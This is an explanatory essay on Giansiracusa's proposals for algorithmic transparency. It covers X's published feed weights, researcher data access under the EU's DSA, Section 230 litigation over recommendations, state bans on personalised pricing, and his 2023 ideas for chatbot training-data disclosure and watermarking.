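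Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that on 13 August X published the code that filters posts and its working weights, in which copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. X also announced a tool to tell users whether the platform had limited the visibility of their account or posts, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. Publishing the weights answered the researchers' complaint that they were missing, but not their complaint about the training data.

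Published weights are easy to misread because each one is multiplied by a predicted probability. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, puts the weight on a predicted "not interested" at −55.72 in December 2026 and the weight on a like at 0.708. At those weights, a predicted 1% chance that a user will reject a post lowers the post's score by about 0.56 points, which a 79% chance of a like would make up. The weights alone do not show which posts rank highest, because whether a post faces a 1% or a 0.01% chance of rejection depends on the model and the user's history.

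Published weights also go out of date. By Mick's reading, X had changed the "not interested" weight four times since August, when it was −43.2, and had omitted from the public code a switch that decides whether posts designed to attract replies lose their points. Mick is an amateur and may have some details wrong, but his reading fits Narayanan's warning that a list of weights is useful only while the company keeps it current. A law that required platforms to publish their weights only once would therefore achieve little.

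Outsiders must also trust that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk said he would invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check is close to what Giansiracusa seems to mean by tighter inspection. It currently depends on the owner's goodwill, and a legal duty would remove that dependence.

Few users will read code, however complete it is. Edelson, Haugen and the computer scientist Damon McCoy have designed "feed cards" for them, which work like the nutrition label on a packet of food. Each card places a feed on four scales:

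- how far it favours active reactions over passive watching
- how narrowly it targets a person's interests
- how much unfamiliar material it introduces
- how strongly it prefers recent posts

It also shows where the posts come from and which data matter most in ranking them. Edelson says the first scale can explain, for example, why a platform like YouTube that wants people to watch for a long time recommends calmer videos, since people tend to end intense experiences sooner.

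The three researchers made cards for Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube from patents, academic papers, leaked documents and company blog posts. These cards may contain mistakes that only the companies could correct, which is a good argument for requiring the companies to fill them in. The cards would suit Giansiracusa's wish to rid algorithms of their "aura of intimidation". But a card describes what a feed's designers are aiming for, and two feeds with identical cards could still differ greatly in how much abuse or falsehood they spread.

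### Access for researchers

To measure those effects, researchers need data about what people saw and how they responded. Giansiracusa does not appear to have published a detailed proposal for giving researchers access to this data, or a position on Section 230, the American law on platforms' liability, so the arguments below on both subjects come from other people.

Outside research can change what platforms do. *The Case for Transparency* (Shiffman and Silverman, 2025) collects cases in which findings by researchers and journalists led platforms to improve their moderation or look harder at state-sponsored influence campaigns. Shiffman and Silverman chose the cases for their influence, so the collection cannot show how often research has that effect. There are also fewer opportunities for such research now. *Better Access* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) notes that tools like CrowdTangle,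 which let outsiders follow what was spreading on Facebook, have disappeared, while platforms make money by supplying public data to advertisers and AI developers.

Article 40 of the EU's DSA requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data, by two routes. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of shares. For data that is not public, a researcher must apply to a national regulator, disclose who funds her, show that she can keep the data secure, and explain how the project would help people understand "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, or the measures against them. If the regulator approves, she becomes a "vetted" researcher and the regulator sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it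 doesn't have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative.

The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. It could supply much of what code releases lack, including records of recommendations and the results of a platform's own experiments. A year is a short time for a study that needs a regulator's approval, a company's cooperation and then analysis, so there is little evidence yet of how well the route works.

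The simpler route, requiring platforms to give researchers data, has gone badly enough to justify caution. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, and that December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) compare X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta and find a growing gap between what the DSA requires and what the platforms' data interfaces allow, creating what they call audit blind spots.

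A right of access may also be of little use to a university that cannot afford to exercise it. Columbia World Projects (2025) and the Hertie School in Berlin consulted more than 120 regulators and researchers about the gaps that public and private funders could fill. Their recommendations include demonstration projects and work with national data protection authorities.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The best-known proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would give independent researchers secure, privacy-protected access to data held by large internet companies. ISD's *Data Access* lists three Democratic and three Republican senators as sponsors, but the version they sponsored lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

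### Is a recommendation the platform's own act?

Disclosure and access help people discover harm, but American lawyers argue mainly about who should pay for it. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the decision to recommend a post.

People who want to narrow Section 230 argue that although a user writes the post, the platform decides to show it to a particular reader. Kennedy, in *In a lawsuit against Meta, the state’s highest court will rule*, notes that online services in 1996 did not promote some users' posts over others to increase engagement and advertising revenue, whereas feeds now exist to do that. *Shoot the Messenger*, a 2025 law review article, similarly argues that companies have stretched Section 230 beyond its original scope. Giansiracusa has not offered his formula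 as an argument for narrowing the law, but it gives this side some support because the company, rather than its users, chooses the weights.

Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* takes the opposite view. It argues that a recommendation is an opinion about what someone would like to see, which the First Amendment protects, so most lawsuits over recommendations would eventually fail. But Section 230 lets courts dismiss them early. Without it, a small service could go bankrupt defending itself, while Meta would hardly notice the cost. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* adds that ranking software also protects users from harmful material, and that a uniform rule could make this protection harder to provide.

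The Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. According to Marichal (2023), in *Section 230 Rightly Protects Voice*, the issue was whether Google acted as a publisher by recommending them. The justices did not decide, because the suit seemed likely to fail either way. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* treats the justices' evident confusion at the hearing as a sign of the statute's ambiguity, which it attributes to repeated errors by Congress and the courts.

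*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The US Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. The majority left open whether this holds for a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, which is roughly the kind Giansiracusa describes.

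Weeks later a federal appeals court used that reasoning against the platforms. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died copying a "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. The court held that Section 230 does not protect a feed that is the platform's own expression, because the law covers only information that somebody else provides. Huddleston warns in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* of a new "moderator's dilemma", in which a service takes on liability by curating its feed.

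Another appeals court disagreed in February 2025. It ruled in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred a suit blaming Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court reasoned that sorting posts is part of publishing them.

Some plaintiffs now avoid the issue by suing over an app's design rather than any particular post. Walker (2026), in *Algorithmic Armor*, supports rethinking the law's protection of design, arguing that platforms now "engineer attention" as well as hosting content. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in such a case, brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. The verdict weakens the claim that suits against large platforms are bound to fail, but it doesn't address the worry about small ones.

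Senator Dick Durbin wants Section 230 to expire. Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* attacks that demand. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would keep Section 230 but require larger platforms to take reasonable care to prevent their ranking software from causing foreseeable injury or death.

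Congress could require Giansiracusa's switches whether it kept Section 230, narrowed it or let it expire. The switches are closest to an idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, in which the legal scholar Daphne Keller suggests that privacy laws may be a useful response to the amplification of harmful content. A rule about personal data does not require officials to decide which posts are harmful.

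A platform could still challenge the switches under the First Amendment by arguing that they force it to change its own expression. A requirement to provide a plain list of the data it uses would probably be easier to defend. A federal appeals court blocked part of a California disclosure law in 2024 because that part made platforms report their views on contested categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

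Giansiracusa does not discuss how adjustable weights could affect liability. The *Anderson* court left open whether Section 230 would have protected TikTok if the girl had found the video by searching for it. A platform could argue that a feed ranked by a user's own weights resembles a search because it follows the user's instructions. His plan might therefore strengthen the platform's defence against claims by the few people who change their settings, but not against claims by everyone who keeps the default.

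## How does he apply the argument to pricing and AI?

Giansiracusa's most recent writing on policy is about algorithmic pricing, in which software sets prices, sometimes using personal data to charge each customer differently. He discussed it in August 2025 in Harvard Law Today's *How Delta Airlines and other companies use dynamic pricing*. That December, in The Boston Globe's *Algorithmic pricing is scary. It doesn't have to be* (2025), he proposed that the law require online sellers to show customers what data goes into a price, much as he wanted Facebook to list the data behind a feed. In January 2026 he discussed on Boston radio when personalised prices are bad and when they aren't, according to Berkman Klein Center's *What To Know About Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

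### Demand and personal data

Delta caused an outcry in the summer of 2025 by telling shareholders that it would use AI to help set domestic fares. It then assured customers that it would not personalise fares. Airlines have long changed their fares with demand, the season and the weather, and Giansiracusa distinguishes this from pricing with personal data. A friend of his who runs a sporting goods shop decides how much stock to order by adding a percentage to last year's sales, which is also an algorithm. He told Harvard Law Today that people become uncomfortable when the data is about them, such as their gender or what they have watched on YouTube.

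"Dynamic pricing" often means fares that rise with demand, but Giansiracusa used it in the interview to mean prices based on personal data, as does a Maryland law. Opponents call this second practice "surveillance pricing", but "personalised pricing" is the plainest name for it.

A seller who personalises prices looks for what Giansiracusa calls the "pain point", the most that a particular customer would pay for a product. The seller can estimate it by finding a "digital twin", an earlier customer with similar searches and viewing habits. If the twin paid $20,000 for a car, the seller can guess that the new customer might pay that too.

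With enough twins, a seller can estimate probabilities, as the software behind a feed does. Suppose a shop buys headphones for $20 a pair and is choosing whether to charge $80 or $100 (these numbers are invented). Among past customers whose histories resemble Ana's, 70% bought at $80 and 60% at $100. Among those who resemble Ben, 60% bought at $80 and 20% at $100. The expected profit at each price is the chance of a sale multiplied by the profit per sale, which is $60 at the lower price and $80 at the higher one.

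| Customer | Chance of buying at $80 | Expected profit at $80 | Chance of buying at $100 | Expected profit at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | $42 | 60% | **$48** |
| Ben | 60% | **$36** | 20% | $16 |

The shop earns most by showing Ana $100 and Ben $80. If it had to charge them both the same price, it would choose $80, which brings in an expected $78 from the two of them, compared with $64 at $100. Personalisation therefore raises Ana's price by $20 and leaves Ben's unchanged.

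To learn those percentages, the shop has to show different prices to similar people and record who buys. That is why Giansiracusa distrusts the grocery delivery company Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes live tests in which 437 shoppers in four cities compared Instacart's prices. The tests showed that the company was charging people different amounts for the same items. Instacart replied that this was a randomised trial and had nothing to do with personal data. That may be true, but Giansiracusa points out that a company would use such trials to gather the data it needs to personalise prices later.

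He argues that personalized pricing differs from haggling because the seller can know far more than the customer. When a market trader and a customer haggled, they could size each other up, and neither knew much. An online seller can buy data from other companies, so even on a customer's first visit it may know what she has searched for and watched, while she knows almost nothing about how it set the price.

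### What should lawmakers object to?

Giansiracusa asks lawmakers to say what they dislike about algorithmic pricing before they decide whether to ban it. He gives examples using an imaginary shopkeeper. Charging 50 cents less than the rival across the street is an algorithm that hardly anyone would mind. A 10% discount for senior citizens uses personal data, and most people accept that too. He calls raising the price for someone who often shops at more expensive stores "not cool", and considers setting prices by race or gender worse.

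So the use of personal data can't be the whole objection, but Giansiracusa does not offer a principle that separates acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. A rule that sellers may lower a price for personal reasons but not raise it would depend on which price counts as normal, since a shop that gives senior citizens 10% off is charging everyone else about 11% more than them. A better test may be whether the seller could announce the rule. Shops advertise senior discounts, but a surcharge for people who shop at expensive stores would probably drive those customers away if they knew about it.

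That test would suit his remedy, which is to require online sellers to provide a button marked "pricing factors". A passenger ordering a ride might click it and see that her fare depended on her location, her star rating and her phone's remaining battery charge. She could then post a screenshot and send it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

The battery example comes from Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks ride companies probably charge more when a passenger's phone is nearly dead because the passenger is desperate. There is now slightly better evidence. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a major ride company who said its app did this. However, this is one person's account, and public evidence of personalised pricing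 is generally limited.

The button would be less informative than Giansiracusa suggests. He is right that programmers choose what data to give the software, so a company could list it. But the passenger could not learn from a list whether her battery level added five dollars to the fare or nothing, and an entry such as "your purchase history" could cover thousands of facts. He also imagines a traveller who clicks the button, sees that her fare depends on rivals' fares and not on her own data, and reports possible collusion. But an airline may watch its rivals in order to undercut them, as his shopkeeper does, and she could not distinguish that from collusion by reading the list.

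He concedes that companies will try to game the rule and that regulators will have trouble enforcing it. Adding the price the customer would have seen if the seller had not used her personal data to the button might help. Ana would then see $80 next to her $100. Giansiracusa has not proposed this, and a seller could inflate the comparison price, as shops do with fake sales.

Unlike the panel he designed for Facebook, the button has no switches. He doesn't say why, but switches would probably work badly for prices. If Ben left his data on to get the lower price and Ana turned hers off, the shop would soon learn that people who turn it off tend to pay more, and it could charge them more.

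### What the states have done

New York had already passed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 when his Globe article appeared, though he does not mention it. The law requires businesses to tell customers when they have used personal data to set a price, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. It has survived a First Amendment challenge from the National Retail Federation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Giansiracusa's button would go further by naming the data used. The ruling is encouraging for his proposal because the button, like the law, would require businesses to disclose only plain facts.

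In 2026 the states moved on to bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts over 100 state and federal bills on the subject that year and compares the three broad state laws passed by August.

| State | Sellers covered by the ban | What the ban forbids | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | Using personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
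| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Personalised prices, except for advertised discounts and some other cases | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries | Personalised prices, higher or lower, except for public discounts and some other cases | August 2027 |

Connecticut also requires other businesses that raise a price in this way to display the words "This price was increased using your personal data". This is more informative than a list of factors in one respect, because the customer learns that the data raised the price.

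The differences among these laws support Giansiracusa's complaint that lawmakers have not settled what they object to. His fear that a hasty ban would abolish senior discounts has not come true, since Connecticut and New Jersey both allow discounts for broad groups on published terms. But the bans could restrict less visible help. He wants to leave room for software that detects when someone is too poor to pay a medical bill and helps her. None of the three bans covers medical bills, but a New Jersey grocer who noticed a struggling family in the store's data and quietly lowered their prices would probably break the law, while a Maryland grocer could do so legally.

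Cities are also passing bans. Seattle's became law in October 2026, and in November the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for one that exempts genuine discounts, such as those for students and veterans. New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June, but Smalley reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. According to ICSC, a trade association for shopping centres, the state bill would also make companies disclose the categories of data behind automated prices that are not personalised. This requirement is closer to Giansiracusa's button than anything else in these measures, but it applies to the prices he thinks bother people least.

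### A ban, or no rule at all?

The privacy group EPIC, in *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), argues that personalised prices make goods less affordable, invade privacy, exploit people when they are most vulnerable and can discriminate by race. Giansiracusa gives the example of a tutoring company that charged more in postcodes with larger Asian populations. Consumer Reports adds that companies can infer shoppers' income or health conditions from their data. A ban would also be easier for shoppers than a button, because they would not have to click on anything, understand a list and find another shop.

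The case for leaving personalised pricing unregulated rests on customers like Ben. Suppose the headphones cost the shop $60 instead of $20. If it had to set a single price, it would now choose $100, because its expected profit from the two customers would be $32, compared with $26 at $80. Ben would then probably go without. If the shop can personalise prices, it still charges Ana $100 but offers Ben $80, so Ben gains and Ana is no worse off. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* makes this argument with a coupon for something a customer has not bought in months, which can produce a sale the shop would otherwise have missed. The argument is sound, but laws that exempt discounts preserve much of the benefit.

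Whether personalisation hurts Ana or helps Ben depends on the shop's costs, which neither of them can see. The Harvard legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein take a middle position in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024). They argue that the effect depends on what customer behaviour the software targets, and they want legal scrutiny where it exploits customers' ignorance. On that view, charging Ana more because she loves music would be easier to defend than doing so because she wrongly believes that cheaper headphones damage her hearing.

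Giansiracusa says governments should "perhaps" try to ban personalised pricing. His button may be more useful for supporting a ban than for replacing one. Witnesses at a US Senate hearing in August 2026 stressed that consumers and regulators have difficulty identifying the practice, and a ban is hard to enforce when regulators can't detect violations. The FTC has the power to ask companies directly, and in October it ordered nine of them, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

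### Ingredients for chatbots

Giansiracusa had already proposed compulsory disclosure for AI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In Scientific American's *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, he called for requiring companies to publish the text they first train a chatbot on and the guidelines they give to the people who score its answers in the next stage of training. He compared the two to the ingredient list on food.

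He also wanted every chatbot to carry a watermark, a hidden pattern in its choice of words. Its maker would register the pattern with a federal agency so that anyone could check where a passage came from. If a chatbot were set to favour a secret half of all words, an ordinary 200-word passage would contain about 100 of the favoured words and a watermarked one perhaps 140, which would almost never happen by chance. Anyone who reworded the passage thoroughly would destroy the pattern.

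He deliberately limited these rules to chatbots so that arguments about autonomous weapons or the "slim but nonzero" chance of an AI catastrophe would not delay them. He does not appear to have published a proposal on catastrophic risk since. Later in 2023, in the Brennan Center's *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*, he and Mekela Panditharatne discussed stronger measures, including outside audits of AI used to run elections and a requirement that companies prove their products safe before release. They presented these as options for lawmakers to debate, so it is unclear how firmly he supports them.

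There is little public information about his work with international bodies. The OECD has a short biography of him on its events website, which suggests that he took part in one of its events. His profile at the Berkman Klein Center mentions work with the OECD and the World Trade Organization without describing it, and he seems to have published nothing about what he did for either.

He has not compared his plans for feeds with his plans for AI, but some parts appear to carry over better than others. Inspection carries over well. Proving a chatbot safe before release resembles aircraft certification, his comparison for feeds, more than anything he proposed for Facebook does, though he has not said what the test should be. Visible inputs are less useful, because a chatbot's training text is far too long for anyone to read and the second stage of training changes how the model uses it. The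 public would probably learn more from the evaluators' guidelines. User control hardly carries over. A platform can weight each person's feed differently, but a user who dislikes Reddit cannot remove it from a chatbot that has already learned from it and can only choose another chatbot.

In May 2026 Giansiracusa argued in Slate that chatbots are like flip-books and reduce to formulas, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *There's a Simple Reason Why I'm Sure A.I. Won't Achieve Consciousness* (2026). If he is right, lawmakers do not need to protect chatbots for their own sake, but a chatbot with no experiences can still harm its users.

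One such harm connects AI to his worries about pricing. He asked Harvard Law Today to imagine someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks and then tells it to buy her a plane ticket. She doesn't know which prices it found, whether it compared them or whether its answer was true. A "pricing factors" button wouldn't help a customer who never visits the page. Her chatbot could read the factors and check the price from several accounts, which Giansiracusa currently advises people to do by hand. But she would benefit only if it served her interests rather than the seller's, and he has not yet proposed a rule to ensure that.
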